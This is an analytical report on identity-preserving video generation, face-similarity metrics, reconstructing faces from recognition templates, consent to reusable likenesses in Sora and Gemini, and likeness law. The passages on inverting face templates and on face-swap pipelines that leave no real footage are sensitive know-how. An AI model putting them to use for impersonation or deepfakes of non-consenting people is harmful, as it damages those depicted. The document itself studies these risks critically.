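Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AnyID*, argue that a single photo cannot be enough, because it doesn't show the far side of a face or how the face moves. In one of their examples, Barack Obama has a mole on one side of his nose that doesn't appear in a photo taken from the other side. AnyID accepts one to five photos or clips. One sets the hairstyle, clothes and background, and the user describes only what should change. The rest supply other angles and expressions.

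AnyID compresses these references with the generator's encoder and keeps them beside the noisy video throughout generation, instead of condensing them into a small code. Users can store and reuse the references, but these are much closer to the original pictures than a small code would be.

AnyID's test compared each generated face with all five references, so a system could not score well just by reproducing one of them. AnyID scored 73.2 out of 100, and Phantom, which received one reference, scored 70.0. Wang and colleagues also tested AnyID with only its main reference, and it scored 72.4. The extra references added less than one point, far less than one would expect from the argument for using them. However, an average score may barely reflect small details such as a mole. The test subjects were also 50 celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Lionel Messi, whose faces Wan may have partly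 learned already, so extra references might help more with a private person.

Three other papers from mid-2026 go back to one photo. Chen and colleagues tried to stop the generator from copying the photo's pose and background. In a video generator, every token has a position, written (t, i, j) for its time, row and column. For a video of T frames with H rows and W columns, they gave the photo's tokens the positions

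(T, H + i, W + j)

which places the photo just after the last frame and diagonally outside the picture. No part of the photo then shares a row or column with any part of the video, so the generator can't simply copy it across point by point. This raised face similarity from 0.541 to 0.573. Randomly flipping, rotating and recolouring the reference photos during training raised it to 0.592.

*KeyID* (Luo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by combining existing tools. The system first generates a video of someone who only roughly resembles the subject. It then swaps the subject's face into five selected frames and generates the movement between them. Although this involves face swapping, the first video is itself generated, so there is no real footage for an investigator to find. Luo and colleagues designed the system for long sequences of actions, in which they say other systems gradually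 lose the person's identity.

Gao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Agentic Enhancement and Semantic Repair*, report that commercial generators have the same trouble. They worked with Seedance 2.0, a closed model, and tied for first place in the face category of a 2026 research competition. Without their corrections, Seedance's videos sometimes drifted from the likeness of the person in the photo, left out objects the user had asked for, or showed the same person twice.

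### What a face-similarity score measures

All these papers rank systems by face similarity. If the recognition network gives the vector a for the reference face and b for a generated one, then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers usually average it over many frames.

The formula's scores depend heavily on the test and on the recognition network, so they are not on an absolute scale. Sang and colleagues scored the same Lynx videos with three networks and got 0.779, 0.699 and 0.781. Phantom's scores vary much more between papers.

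| Test | Phantom | ConsisID |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues (Phantom-14B) | 0.699 | 0.418 |
| Sang and colleagues, InsightFace network | 0.659 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, ArcFace network | 0.537 | 0.566 |
| Chen and colleagues, CurricularFace network | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| Gao and colleagues, ArcFace network (Phantom-14B) | 0.239 | – |

Even the ranking of methods can depend on which network scores them. When Chen and colleagues scored one set of videos with two networks, ConsisID scored higher than Phantom on one and lower on the other. Slot-ID's lead of 0.03 over Phantom-14B therefore might not hold with a different scoring network.

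A generator can also score well above zero without seeing a photo of the person. Chen and colleagues' generator scored 0.284 with no photo, probably because the written requests described the subject, for example as a 30-year-old man with messy brown hair, stubble and a mole on his right cheek. Luo and colleagues reported a lower score, 0.228, on the same test faces for Concat-ID, which does receive the photo. A score of 0.25 may therefore mean only that the generator produced someone of the right age and colouring.

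Some systems also use the score while making the video. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to increase ArcFace similarity, then reported ArcFace similarity as a result. KeyID tries the face swap on a range of frames and keeps those with the highest ArcFace scores. The improvement can still be real. Chen and colleagues' added training raised the score by 0.026 on ArcFace and by 0.027 on CurricularFace, which they had not trained against. But both networks are built to recognize faces, and they may miss the same differences that people would notice.

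People's ratings sometimes differ sharply from the automatic scores. In Lai and colleagues' test, the smaller version of Phantom scored 0.467 for face similarity, against 0.671 for a system called EchoVideo, but human raters gave Phantom 3.352 for resemblance and EchoVideo 2.856. The raters saw only 15 subjects, and the automatic scores came from a larger test, so some of the difference could be chance. Gao and colleagues found a similar disagreement on 50 videos. The version of their system with the best ArcFace score, 0.587, got 3.68 from human judges, who considered both identity and video quality. The final version scored lower on ArcFace, at 0.544, but got 4.01 from the judges.

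A high face-recognition score does not mean that a video would fool someone. A recognition network is designed to ignore expression and lighting, so it can give a high score to a face with a frozen smile or light coming from the wrong side. It scores only the face, so errors elsewhere, such as a violin bow that misses the strings, don't affect the result. Averaging scores across frames can hide a brief distortion that a viewer would notice at once. If the software scores only the faces it detects, it may also leave out frames in which the face is hidden.

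Copying the reference picture can even raise a system's resemblance score. In Sang and colleagues' test, SkyReels-A2, which also works from compressed pictures, came second to Lynx for resemblance but last for following requests, because it tended to paste in the reference. A stiff copy like this makes a poor fake, even if it scores well for resemblance.

A fake does not always need a high score to deceive someone. A stranger who has seen one small picture of a politician may accept a rough likeness, even if the politician's sister might notice that the smile is wrong. The raters in these studies knew the videos were generated and judged how closely they matched a reference. To find out whether viewers would be deceived, researchers have to show them real and generated footage and ask which is which.

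### Whether a face-recognition database is a store of person codes

Face-recognition systems usually store each face as a template, a vector that their network calculates from a photo. If a generator can turn such a vector back into a face, an organisation that holds templates of its customers or employees may already have something close to a person code for each of them.

Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) showed in *Arc2Face* that a generator can do this for still images. They adapted Stable Diffusion to work from ArcFace's 512 numbers alone. The prompt is always "photo of a ⟨id⟩ person", and the system puts the face vector where the embedding of ⟨id⟩ would go. Stable Diffusion expects 768 numbers there, so the system fills the remaining 256 places with zeros. The team then retrained both the text encoder and the generator until the text encoder worked as a converter for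 faces.

This took a very large number of faces. A model trained on a standard collection of 70,000 portraits, with one picture per person, produced poor likenesses. Arc2Face used about 21 million pictures of a million people, taken from a face-recognition collection and sharpened by software.

Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues tested Arc2Face on 500 faces it had not been trained on, making five images of each. The images had an average similarity of 0.74 to the original face and 0.37 to the closest face in the training data, so the system was not just reproducing a lookalike from that data. These results call for some caution because the 500 faces were computer-generated, and ArcFace was used both to produce the input and to measure the similarity. The paper reports similar results from a second test with another network, and 50 volunteers strongly preferred Arc2Face's likenesses to InstantID's.

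Arc2Face draws only a face, and only one per image. *Arc2Avatar* (2025) uses it to turn one photo into a 3D head that can change expression. Lynx's face-recognition tokens go further towards video, since Lynx scored 0.655 using only 512 numbers, without the photo's other features. At two bytes each, those numbers take up 1 KB, an eightieth of the estimated size of Slot-ID's tokens.

However, a database may use a different recognition network from the one the generator expects. Han, Li and Denzler (2026) tested this case in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, using six networks, four of them designed to protect privacy. They trained their method on one public collection of portraits and tested it on 1,000 pictures of other people. A rebuilt face counted as a success if a separate recognition system, set so that it would wrongly accept 1% of strangers,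 accepted the face as the same person.

Only 5% to 8% of the rebuilt faces passed when the generator received the templates directly. Adding a small network that translates one kind of template into another raised the figure to between 68% and 84%, depending on the network that had made the template. Three of the four privacy-protecting networks offered almost no protection. They disguise the picture before the recognition network processes it, but the resulting template still describes the face.

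Scrambling the template itself worked better, though not always. Han and colleagues tried three such methods, testing the rebuilt faces on four recognition systems. With two of the methods, no more than 16% of rebuilt faces passed three of the systems, but the fourth, a lightweight network suited to phones, still accepted between 50% and 79%. With the third method, more than half of the rebuilt faces passed every system.

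So the claim is partly right. An unprotected template usually contains enough information to rebuild a face that another recognition system will accept. But before a generator can use it, someone has to train a translator, which requires running photos through the recognition network that made the template. A stolen template from an unknown network would be much harder to use.

A rebuilt face may pass a face recognition check and still look wrong to a person. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) reports that earlier methods produced eyes, noses and mouths that were too smooth, and proposes a way to sharpen them. A template also holds little information about hair and none about build, voice or movement, so a generator has to invent them. Even so, an organisation that deletes its photographs but keeps unprotected templates, however the law classifies them, still has most of what it needs to reconstruct the faces.

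## What it means to consent to a reusable likeness

An employee who lets her company photograph her face for an office door lock has agreed only to that use. The company may now hold a template that a generator could turn back into her face, but she hasn't given it permission to make a training video that shows her explaining the fire drill.

Consent makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong a person. Surgery, for example, is assault if the patient hasn't agreed to it. But agreement has this effect only under certain conditions, and much of the thinking about them comes from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in their 1947 judgment on Nazi doctors, requires that the subject of an experiment be capable of consenting, understand what it involves, choose without force or deceit, and be able to end it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also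 requires consent to be specific, so agreeing to one purpose doesn't cover another.

For a reusable likeness, the conditions come to this:

- The right person agrees. Normally that is the person whose likeness it is, though a parent may decide for a small child.
- She is informed. She knows what the company will store, who can use it and roughly how realistic the results are.
- Her agreement is specific. It covers some uses, users and periods and leaves others out.
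- She is free to refuse, without losing a job or a friend over it.
- She can revoke her agreement later.

People can validly agree to things that nobody can undo, such as donating a kidney. Revoking consent therefore means preventing what hasn't happened yet. Under the GDPR, likewise, withdrawing consent doesn't make a company's earlier lawful use of the data unlawful. A video already online is an awkward case because its maker has finished with it but people go on watching it.

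### Checking who agreed

Sora and Gemini both created a person's likeness from a recording made for that purpose. OpenAI called the Sora feature "cameos" when the app came out in September 2025 and later renamed it "characters". Gemini's avatars became widely available to paying users in June 2026. Sharma (2026) described making one that month in *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*. Sharma looked into a phone camera, turned slowly from side to side and read out random numbers, and within seconds had a double with the same face and voice.

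Having to read specific numbers aloud makes it hard to enrol somebody else. A man may have hours of video of his former girlfriend, but he is unlikely to have her reading those digits in that order. In *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, Google also says that the account's owner must make the recording, and tells users to keep other people, other voices and even pictures of faces out of it. A recording that meets these requirements is good evidence that the right person was in front of the camera, but weaker evidence that she wanted to be there. A forger whose software can re-animate a face live might also still get past them.

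When Sora launched, OpenAI set out to block videos of real people unless they had opted in with a cameo, and it restricted uploads of photorealistic pictures of people (*Sora 2 System Card*, 2025). By 23 March 2026, it had relaxed this rule to let users make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people shown had consented (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). OpenAI then relied on the uploader's word and might never hear from the person in the picture. It filtered these videos more strictly than those made with characters, which could limit the harm from false attestations but not identify them.

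Google took a similar step with Vids in November 2026. Vids already offered personal avatars, which are made from a selfie and a voice sample and work only with the account holder's own face, according to Bonggolto's *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (2026). The new avatars that Mehta described start from an uploaded photo. According to HelenTech's *Google Vids、アップロードした画像からカスタムアバターを作成可能に* (2026), the photo can come from the user's computer, Google Drive or Google Photos, where many people keep pictures of their friends. An organisation's administrators can switch off personal avatars, but they have no setting for the photo-based ones.

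The steps that Mehta and HelenTech describe go straight from choosing an image to processing it, without requiring the person in the photo to prove who she is or agree to anything. Google may still check in the background, for instance by comparing the photo with the account holder's selfie. McNeal (2026), in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost*, reports that Google ties an avatar to the account holder's likeness, but McNeal is writing about personal avatars, and it isn't clear that the rule extends to uploaded photos. If it doesn't, a user with a clear photo of a colleague could make an avatar of her, although it would have to speak in one of Google's stock voices. McNeal also reports that a day after announcing custom avatars, Google postponed their release to personal accounts without explaining why.

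### What the person knows and what she agrees to

Someone who makes a Gemini avatar can watch it, so she soon learns much more about how realistic it is than she would from reading a description. Sharma thought the avatar could easily fool someone who didn't know the reporter well, and that most acquaintances wouldn't notice.

A user learns less about where her recording will go. The August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that the company stores recordings in the user's Google Account, deletes them after three years without use, and doesn't train its generative models on them except to address abuse or harm. It also says that Google may use them to make content across "certain Google services", but doesn't list them all. YouTube has a separate setting for avatar data stored with a channel. Deleting the data in one place leaves it in the other, so a user who deletes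 her avatar in Gemini could easily think she has deleted all of the data.

The two companies offered different ways to make consent specific. Sora's users could choose who had access to their character: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone. They could also restrict what it did. At launch, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gave the example of a character who always wears a fedora. *Characters*, which describes a later version, suggests keeping a character out of violent or political videos. It also describes a Strict mode for use with people the owner didn't follow, which limited changes to her appearance and kept her out of embarrassing situations. The mode was also meant to keep features such as her religion and gender presentation broadly consistent, without her having to think of each restriction.

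In Gemini, the owner of an avatar enters the Gmail address of each person who may use it, and she can set a date when that person's access ends. As of the end of October 2026, Google's instructions describe no way for her to rule out particular subjects, such as politics, although the company's general rules on prohibited content still apply. Until the access ends, she has to trust each person about what they do with her likeness. The expiry date is still useful because people forget what they have shared, and Sora's published controls don't include one.

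The recipient of a Gemini avatar has to accept it before using it. This spares people from unwanted avatars but doesn't protect the owner, who has already agreed.

### Pressure to agree

Neither product requires people to record themselves, so pressure is more likely to come from other people. Google sells Vids to businesses, and it switched personal avatars on by default for organisations when it added them in July 2026, according to Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026). If a manager who wants fifty training videos asks a new employee to record an avatar, she may agree because she is still on probation. She would still pass the verification step, since she is the right person reading the right numbers.

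An employer could reduce the pressure on an employee to agree to an avatar by offering a stock presenter instead and not recording who chose which. It could also agree in advance to stop using the avatar when the employee leaves. Software can't easily do any of this, because it can't distinguish a willing employee from a nervous one.

Friends can also put pressure on one another, though it is milder. If everyone else in a group has opened their characters to one another, a person who refuses may seem to distrust them. Sora's setting for approved people let a user share her character with some friends and not others, but those she left out might well notice.

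### Withdrawing consent and deleting the likeness

Sora gave the owner of a character unusually good information about its use. She could see every video that included it, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete any of them. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that the app also notified people when someone used their cameo. Other users couldn't download drafts containing her character, so deleting a draft probably removed the only copy, unless someone had filmed the screen. She could also revoke a person's access at any time, and blocking users stopped them from using her character.

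People who own an avatar in Gemini can stop new videos but have less control over old ones. If a woman removes her brother's access, he can't make any more images or videos with her avatar, but the ones he has already made remain. If she deletes the avatar, Google removes her selfie and voice data but leaves published videos in place. Google's instructions explain how to list the people who can use her avatar, but not how to list what those people have made. She may therefore have to ask her brother what he has made, and then ask him to delete it.

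There are good reasons to protect an old video that a person saw and approved, even if she later changes her mind. When a family has made a birthday video with six people's avatars, it would be odd to let one cousin erase it years later after a quarrel. Erasing a film made with an actor's permission would also destroy the filmmaker's work. These reasons are much weaker for a video the person never knew about, since she hadn't accepted it.

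When OpenAI closed Sora, everyone lost access to the app at once. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company promised to permanently delete any data associated with a person's use of Sora, after a final period for exporting videos if it could offer one. As of August 2026, the page gave no date and didn't mention characters or the recordings behind them, though "any data" ought to include both. Users could meanwhile export what they had created. If a man had exported a video with his friend's character in it, OpenAI could delete its own copy but not the one on his laptop, and the friend could no longer open the app to see that the video existed.

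### The argument from unforeseen videos

A user can satisfy every check at the moment of recording and still find, a year later, a video that she would never have agreed to. The argument that her consent doesn't cover it runs as follows:

1. Consent covers a use only if the person could have foreseen that kind of use when she gave it.
2. A person code can produce kinds of video that she could not have foreseen.
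3. So her consent to the recording doesn't cover every video that someone later makes from it.

A person code supports the second premise better than a photograph does. A photograph shows something that happened while the person in it was in front of the camera, and an actor usually reads the script first. But a person code works with any sentence a user can type, so the person would have to anticipate what strangers might want to see her do. Willison, a software developer, discusses a Sora user's discovery that the account using someone's likeness contained only fetish videos of heavily pregnant women. He doubts that any filter could cover the full range of such interests. A person deciding whether to share her likeness would find it at least as hard to anticipate them.

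The technology also changes after the recording. Google stores the selfie and the voice sample, so it could presumably make a new code from them whenever it has a better generator. Someone who consented in 2026 because her avatar was slightly stiff may have a much more convincing one in 2028 without recording anything new.

The first premise is harder to defend, because whether someone foresaw a thing depends on how we describe it. A woman who records a character for Sora foresees "videos of me", and if that description is enough, she foresaw all of them and the argument fails. If the description must be as detailed as "a video of me in blue shoes on a ferry in the rain", she foresaw none of them and would have to consent again even if only her shoes changed.

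The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the related point that a patient who consents to a treatment under some description doesn't thereby consent to everything that follows from it, because the patient may not know what follows. This explains why consent to "videos of me" isn't enough, but it doesn't settle how detailed the description has to be.

One workable test is whether the unexpected part of a video would have changed her decision to consent. The colour of her shoes almost certainly wouldn't have, but a video in which she recommends a high-interest lender or prays in a religion that isn't hers might have, even though neither is violent or sexual. This test suits the purpose of consent, which is to let people decide about the things that matter to them.

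This argument is difficult to apply, though, because the person making the video has to guess what the person shown would mind, and a company with millions of users has to guess for all of them. People also differ in what they mind. A judge may object to strangers seeing a video of her falling into a canal, even if a comedian would be happy with it. The argument therefore gives a clear answer only in extreme cases, and in the rest somebody has to ask the person shown.

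### Model releases and other blanket permissions

People already give permission for uses they can't foresee. A model who signs a broad release lets a photographer sell her picture to customers neither of them has met. Donors to biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, often agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. If these agreements are valid, the first premise looks too strict. An adult who says "use my face for anything" knows some uses may surprise her, and refusing to take her at her word seems to treat her as a child.

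Jake Paul, a boxer and online celebrity, is close to a real example. In *Forgiveness Before Permission*, Rosenberg describes how Paul let the public make Sora videos with his cameo. Users soon posted many clips of him in absurd situations. He jokingly threatened to sue them, then revealed that he was an investor in OpenAI and celebrated more than a billion views in six days. He could hardly have foreseen each clip, but it would be strange to say that the users wronged him.

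Paul's case shows that an open permission can be valid, since he understood publicity, profited from it, and could still withdraw. It is much weaker evidence about a student who chooses the same "everyone" setting so that her friends can find her character quickly. She may not know that strangers will use her character, or what they will use it for.

The comparison with model releases is also imperfect. A release covers pictures from a particular session, and the model knows what she wore and did there. The customer can still embarrass her by cropping a picture or putting a slogan beside it, so stock-photo agencies commonly forbid defamatory uses and put extra conditions on sensitive subjects. But an ordinary release doesn't let the customer decide what she did in the session. Biobanks usually have a committee that reviews each new study, so donors agree to unknown research on the understanding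 that somebody will look at it first.

The main reply to the objection is that a person can limit her permission by restricting who uses her likeness, for what purpose and until when. Sora and Gemini each offer some of these controls. She then has to know those limits and trust the company to enforce them, but she doesn't have to foresee every video.

That trust is reasonable for subjects the company has named in advance. OpenAI tested Sora's filters on thousands of prompts written to evade them, and reported that the share of unsafe outputs caught ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. At those rates, a large service would still let some unsafe videos through. The rates also don't measure how well the filters catch unwanted videos outside the tested categories.

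If people approved each finished video, they wouldn't have to predict how their likeness would be used, because they could see the result. Axios reports that cameo owners could approve a use or delete the video. This works for someone whose likeness appears in four videos a month, but Paul could not have watched everything people made with his. And by the time someone finds a degrading draft of themselves, both they and the user who made it have already seen it.

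The objection qualifies the argument but doesn't defeat it. A person can agree to videos she can't foresee, but she has to know she is doing so, and reading numbers aloud to a phone doesn't express that agreement. The more open-ended her permission is, the more she needs a way to withdraw it, because withdrawal is her only remedy for the videos she didn't foresee.

### Twins and lookalikes

Suppose one of two identical twins records an avatar of herself and uses it to make a video in which she sings badly at a wedding. The avatar was made from her own face with her consent, but viewers may still think they are watching her sister. The resemblance doesn't give her sister a veto over the video. If it did, each twin would need the other's permission to post an ordinary holiday photo.

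The case changes if she sets the video in her sister's office and has the figure call itself by her sister's name. The video then depicts the sister, who didn't consent, even though the numbers still come from the twin who did. The right person to ask is therefore the one the video presents, regardless of who supplied the reference clip. The same applies if an advertiser hires a film star's lookalike, makes a code from him with his full agreement, and puts him in the star's best-known costume.

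An automatic check would probably miss both cases. Face-recognition software often struggles to tell identical twins apart, and here it would correctly match the avatar to the account holder, because only the name, the clothes and the room are false.

Even when working only from a written description, a video generator will sometimes produce a face that partly resembles a real person's. This accidental resemblance is a separate case because nobody used the person's likeness on purpose, and there was no one to ask beforehand. But once the person complains and the maker can see the resemblance, continuing to use the figure in an advertisement is a deliberate choice.

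### A friend's holiday clip

A man films his friend waving on a beach for ten seconds, and she doesn't mind when he sends the clip to their friends. Later he uses two seconds of it to make a person code. He probably owns the copyright in the clip, and she agreed to be in it. OpenAI's March 2026 rule treated these as separate matters by requiring uploaders to attest that they had both the rights to the media and the consent of the people in it.

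A man who makes a reusable code for a friend's likeness without asking her may sincerely believe that he has her consent. Friends often rely on such guesses, for example when borrowing an umbrella, and they are usually right. A video of her riding a dolphin, sent only to her, may be just as harmless. But he could ask her in less time than it took to make the code, and his guess about one video doesn't cover the thousands of others he could make with it, including any he makes after they fall out.

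To consent to a use, a person has to foresee it and also agree to it. A few years from now, everyone may know that two seconds of film is enough to make a code. She could then foresee, as she waved, that he might make one from the clip. But foreseeing it wouldn't mean she had agreed to it, just as people who foresee burglaries when they go on holiday don't consent to them.

The clip may also show strangers. A family eating ice cream behind her hasn't consented, and the man has no way to ask them. To avoid this, Google tells Gemini users to record with nobody in the background.

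### Children who grow up

Google allows only adults to make Gemini avatars and tells account holders not to let minors record themselves. OpenAI allowed teenagers to use Sora, with limits on how others could use their likenesses, and barred children under 13 from all its products. OpenAI applied tighter filters to anything a user made from an uploaded picture or cameo in which its software detected a possible minor. From March 2026 a parent could also upload a family photo, but OpenAI restricted videos made from pictures of children more than those made from pictures of adults.

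A six-year-old can't consent to a person code, because she can't understand what it is. Her parents can decide for her, as they do about vaccinations, but a vaccination is meant to benefit the child, while a comic video of her is mostly for other people's benefit. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents hold some of a child's choices in trust and should keep them open until she is old enough to make them. How she appears in public as an adult is probably one of those choices.

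In 1975 the mother of the actor Brooke Shields signed releases that let a photographer use pictures of her ten-year-old daughter for any purpose. Shields later sued to stop him, but in 1983 New York's highest court held that she could not withdraw the consent her mother had given. Whatever its legal merits, the decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that consent belongs to the person whose likeness is used. The case also concerned a fixed set of pictures, whereas a code made from the same child could have kept producing new ones during the lawsuit.

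A code also preserves a child's appearance at the age she was recorded. At 25 she may look so different that strangers who see the videos won't recognise her, but her name may be attached to them and her schoolfriends will remember her face. It seems reasonable that a parent's permission should lapse when the child grows up, and that she should be able to delete the code without her parents' help. In practice that is difficult if the code is in her father's account, especially if he has forgotten about it or she never knew it existed.

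Adults change too, though less. A woman who has left a religion may not want her likeness to keep wearing that religion's clothing. Strict mode is meant to keep her religion consistent, but this would help her only if it used her current beliefs rather than those she held when she recorded her character.

### People who have died

Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so no one could ask him to consent to generated videos of himself. In October 2025, Sora users made clips of him that OpenAI and his estate later described as disrespectful. iAfrica reports that King's daughter and Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop making videos of their fathers.

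Reports differ on how this could happen in an app that required people to opt in. iAfrica says users easily got round the protections for public figures, while Rosenberg writes that OpenAI allowed celebrities' likenesses only if they were dead. Rosenberg's account fits OpenAI's own response better. In a joint statement with the estate, which Fortune (2025) quotes, the company maintained that depicting historical figures involves free speech interests, but accepted that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likenesses. Authorised representatives could now ask OpenAI to stop using a dead person's likeness. According to Fortune, it wasn't immediately clear who counted as a historical figure or whether each estate would have to apply separately. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly restricted videos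 of Michael Jackson and Mister Rogers, the children's television presenter, only after estates and an actors' union protested.

Rosenberg objects that this arrangement makes families search the internet for abuse and then ask the company to act. The arrangement also fails to protect dead people who have no estate to act for them. An opt-in rule would protect them, but it would stop a teacher from making a short film about a medieval king whose heirs nobody can identify.

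The conditions of consent can't settle whether a video of Martin Luther King Jr. wrongs him, because he is no longer alive to consent. The philosopher Epicurus held that death can't harm us, since we no longer exist when it comes. On that view, a mocking video of King wrongs only the living, such as his children. But many people believe that breaking a deathbed promise or ignoring a will wrongs the person who died, even if no relative ever finds out. If they are right, a video that shows King ridiculing the cause he was killed for could wrong him too.

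An estate's permission is worth having, because relatives often know what the person cared about and have feelings of their own to protect. But they are still judging on the person's behalf, and they may also earn money from the result. Instructions the person left while alive would be better evidence, though these also can't account for videos the person didn't foresee. An actor who agreed in 2026 to appear in one more film after his death has not agreed to appear in casino advertisements. He also can't change his mind once he is dead, so such instructions should probably have a narrow scope and an end date. The legal powers of next of kin and the legal limits on such licences are a separate matter.

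King never made a character. The generator had presumably learned his face from captioned footage, so deleting a recording would not have helped his family, and OpenAI could only block requests and finished videos.

### Codes on a company's servers and files on strangers' computers

All the controls in Sora and Gemini depend on the company keeping the code. When an owner removes someone's access, that person's next request fails because it has to go through the company's computers. The company can also enforce an expiry date, refuse certain subjects and show the owner what others have made. None of this is possible if the code is in a file on a stranger's computer.

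An adapter of 52 MB, the size worked out earlier, would fit on any phone. Suppose a woman makes an adapter of herself for a friend's film, and the friend posts the adapter on a public site. She changes her mind a week later and he takes it down at once, but 200 people have already downloaded it. Each of them can run it at home with an openly released generator, without an account, a filter or a record of what they make, and each can pass it on. She can announce publicly that she has withdrawn her consent, so that anyone who keeps using the file knows he is acting against her wishes, but she can't find out who those people are.

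Publishing a file that lets a video generator reproduce a person's likeness is close to irreversible for that person. Anyone who asks a person to release such a file should say so, and calling the consent "revocable" would be misleading. A licence attached to the file may forbid political videos, but it works only if strangers read and obey it.

The difference is sometimes smaller than it seems. Vids saves a photo-based avatar inside the video project, and HelenTech reports that copying the project copies the avatar too. The copies stay within Google's systems, where Google could in principle find them all, but the person in the photo may not know how many projects contain her. An adapter will slowly go out of date as people move to newer generators that can't use it, though this does little to protect the person if the original clip is also in circulation.

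Leaving a likeness with a company carries its own risk, because the company can change the rules. Someone who recorded a cameo in September 2025 joined an app that was supposed to exclude real people who hadn't opted in. Six months later the app accepted photos of other people if the uploader said those people had consented, and a month after that the app was no longer available. She could have deleted her character when the rules changed, but only if she noticed the change.

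## Who holds rights over a likeness

A woman whose adapter is on 200 strangers' computers can't make them delete it just by changing her mind. Whether a court would help her depends on where she and they live and what they do with the file. Legislators and judges have protected people's likenesses in four main ways:

- A right of publicity lets a person control the commercial use of her identity.
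- Personality and privacy rights protect her dignity and private life, whether or not anyone earns money from her likeness.
- A right over imitations works rather like copyright. Other people need her permission to publish a realistic copy of her.
- Data protection law limits what people and organisations may do with information about her, including measurements of her face.

Copyright itself seldom helps. It usually belongs to whoever filmed a clip, and nobody can hold copyright in a face.

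Suppose a man downloads three clips that his neighbour has posted publicly and makes a person code from them. He generates a harmless video of her juggling oranges and keeps it on his laptop. Later he shows it to some friends, and then he uses it to advertise his juice bar, all without asking her.

The table shows where she could object if each law applied to them both. It also covers the possibility that he posted the video publicly for fun between the dinner and the advert.

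| Law | Makes the code | Makes and keeps the video | Shows it to friends | Posts it for fun | Uses it in the advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity, most US states | no | no | no | usually no | yes |
| Article 1019, China | unclear | probably | probably | yes | yes |
| GDPR, European Union | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Biometric privacy law, Illinois | possibly | no | no | no | possibly |
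| Proposed Danish amendment | no | no | probably no | yes | yes |
| NO FAKES Act, a US bill | only if he publishes it | no | probably no | yes | yes |

### The right of publicity

The right of publicity began with a dispute between two American chewing-gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and its rival Topps persuaded some of them to sign with it too. In 1953 a federal appeals court held that a player had a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from any right to privacy, and could grant it exclusively to one company.

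Laws protecting a person's likeness vary by US state, and some states have none. California's statute lets any living person sue someone who knowingly uses their name, voice, photograph or likeness in an advert without their consent. They can claim the advertiser's profits from the use, plus either their own losses or $750, whichever is greater. The person doesn't have to be famous, but an unknown person's fee for an advert would be small, so few lawyers would take the case for a share of the winnings.

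The picture doesn't need to come from a camera. In 1992 another appeals court let the television presenter Vanna White sue Samsung under California's common law over an advert showing a robot in a blonde wig and gown beside a game-show board. If that robot could evoke White's identity, a realistic video of the neighbour would evoke the neighbour's.

Until the advert appears, however, the man has done nothing commercial, so in most states he can make the code, keep the video and show it to anyone he likes without infringing this right.

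Heirs' rights also depend on the state. California protects a dead person's likeness for 70 years if it had commercial value when the person died, and New York protects performers and other commercially valuable personalities for 40. Neither rule would help the neighbour's children much. News reports and commentary are generally exempt, and so is some art. In 2001, California's highest court held that this exemption depends on whether an artist has added enough of his own expression or has mainly reproduced a celebrity's likeness. It decided that charcoal portraits of the Three Stooges, printed on T-shirts, did not add enough. A person code is built to produce a faithful likeness, so someone who uses one would find that defence harder to make, although the invented scene around the face might help.

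Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 went further by also making people liable for distributing software or another tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorisation. An adapter that generates only the neighbour fits that description quite well. If the man posted it for others to download, she could plausibly sue before anybody had made a video, but she couldn't use this rule against a file he kept to himself.

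### Personality and privacy rights

In 1898 two photographers got into the room where the German statesman Otto von Bismarck lay dead and took a picture of the body. The scandal contributed to a German law of 1907, which requires anyone who wants to distribute or publicly display a person's picture to get that person's consent first. Everyone has this right, famous or not, and the publisher's motive doesn't matter. For ten years after a person's death, the consent must come from close relatives.

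Under the German rule, the neighbour could object to the advert and to a public post. She might also object if the man sent copies to his dinner guests, since that is a kind of distribution, but probably not if he only showed them the video on his phone. The rule makes exceptions for pictures from contemporary history, pictures of public gatherings and pictures of places where people appear incidentally, unless publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. These exceptions are meant for records of real events, so an invented video does not fit them well.

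A person generally can't sell her personality rights outright, because they are tied to her, but she can license a use of them. German courts have relaxed this slightly for people who have died. In 1999 the country's highest civil court let Marlene Dietrich's daughter claim damages for unauthorised commercial use of her mother's name and picture, and in 2006 it limited such claims to ten years after death.

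Article 1019 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, explicitly forbids infringing a person's right to her likeness by defacing the likeness or forging it with information technology. It also forbids making, using or publishing her likeness without consent unless another law permits it. The Code dropped the profit motive that earlier Chinese law had required.

Because Article 1019 covers making a likeness as well as publishing it, the neighbour in China could probably object to the video while it was still on the man's laptop. He might cite Article 1020, which permits reasonable use of already public pictures for personal study or art appreciation. That exception fits copying a public portrait to practise drawing, but it is less clear that it covers generating a video of her doing something she never did.

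It is harder to say whether the law covers the code. The Civil Code defines a likeness as a person's external image, shown in some medium, by which others can identify her, and nobody could identify a woman by looking at the code, which is 80 kilobytes of numbers. Her lawyer could reply that making the code is the first stage of the forgery that Article 1019 prohibits. Both readings seem reasonable.

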